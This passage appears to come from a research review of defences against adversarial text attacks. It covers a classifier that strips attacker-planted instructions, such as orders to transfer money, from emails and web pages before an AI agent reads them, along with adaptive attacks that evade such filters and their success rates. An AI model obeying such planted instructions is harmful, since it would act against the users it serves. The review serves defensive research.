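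The other detector looks for malicious instructions. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may come across a sentence planted by an attacker, such as an order to send money to a certain account. The classifier in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) removes such sentences before the agent sees them. It uses the sentence, the user's request and the surrounding text.

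For adversarial training, a language model paraphrased the planted instructions without feedback from the classifier. The test used a much stronger attack that repeatedly revised each instruction based on the defended agent's responses. The classifier had never trained on this attack's output. Before paraphrase training, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of cases on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 52.5% when the agent had no defence. Paraphrase training could reduce the rate to zero, with a modest further drop in the share of tasks the agent completed. Without an attack, the classifier had already lowered that share from 65.8% to 57.6%.

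Label noise is probably less of a problem here, because an order to transfer money remains malicious however someone phrases it, and the researchers did not select paraphrases for their ability to fool the classifier. But the benefit of paraphrase training varied by domain. In banking and Slack tasks, it made attacks much less successful with little or no loss of usefulness. In GitHub tasks, it made the agent much less useful for a small gain in security. The training data was modelled on banking, Slack and travel tasks, but not GitHub tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

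Shifting the classifier's input vectors directly, without paraphrases, worked nearly as well. The gain may therefore come less from learning about paraphrases than from becoming less sensitive to small changes in general.

### Rewriting the input first

A defender can also clean up each text before classifying it, without changing the classifier. This works very well for some character attacks. Mady and colleagues wrote a program that replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and deletes invisible characters. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, it raised detection from 85.8% for texts with look-alike letters and 73.8% for texts with invisible spaces to 97.0% for both, the same rate as for unaltered text. It did not change the results on two other collections without these alterations.

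Paraphrases are harder to undo, because a sentence has no standard wording to restore. The defender has to choose a style and rewrite every text in it. The fake-news detector AdSent, for example, rewrites every article in a neutral style. SheepDog is trained on restyled articles instead, so it doesn't need to rewrite an article before classifying it.

Bethany and colleagues chose plain language. Because the successful rewrites were long, complicated and full of hedges, they had GPT-4o simplify each claim before the fact-checking systems saw it. It was told to keep the exact meaning but remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers. The attack's success rate fell against all four systems:

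| System | Without simplification | With simplification | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65.18% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 48.50% |
| Sonar | 19.95% | 10.43% | 47.73% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 39.93% |

The "up to 65.18%" reduction in the paper's abstract is for ICL alone. ClaimBuster still failed on most claims because simpler words don't necessarily match the wording of its evidence.

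Some of the attack's successes may have depended on verdicts that change when the same text is submitted again, so resubmitting the rewrites unchanged might also have lowered its success rate. The paper doesn't report accuracy on ordinary claims after simplification. Simplification may well reduce it, since a true claim can become false if it loses a word like "reportedly".

It is also unclear how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it and searched for claims that still worked after simplification. Liu and colleagues ran a comparable test on DataFilter, a language model that strips instructions from a text before an agent reads it. On AgentDojo, DataFilter cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 59.6% to 12.8%, while the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell only from 65.8% to 64.2%. Attacks that adapted to DataFilter succeeded 33.8% of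 the time, compared with 52.5% against an undefended agent.
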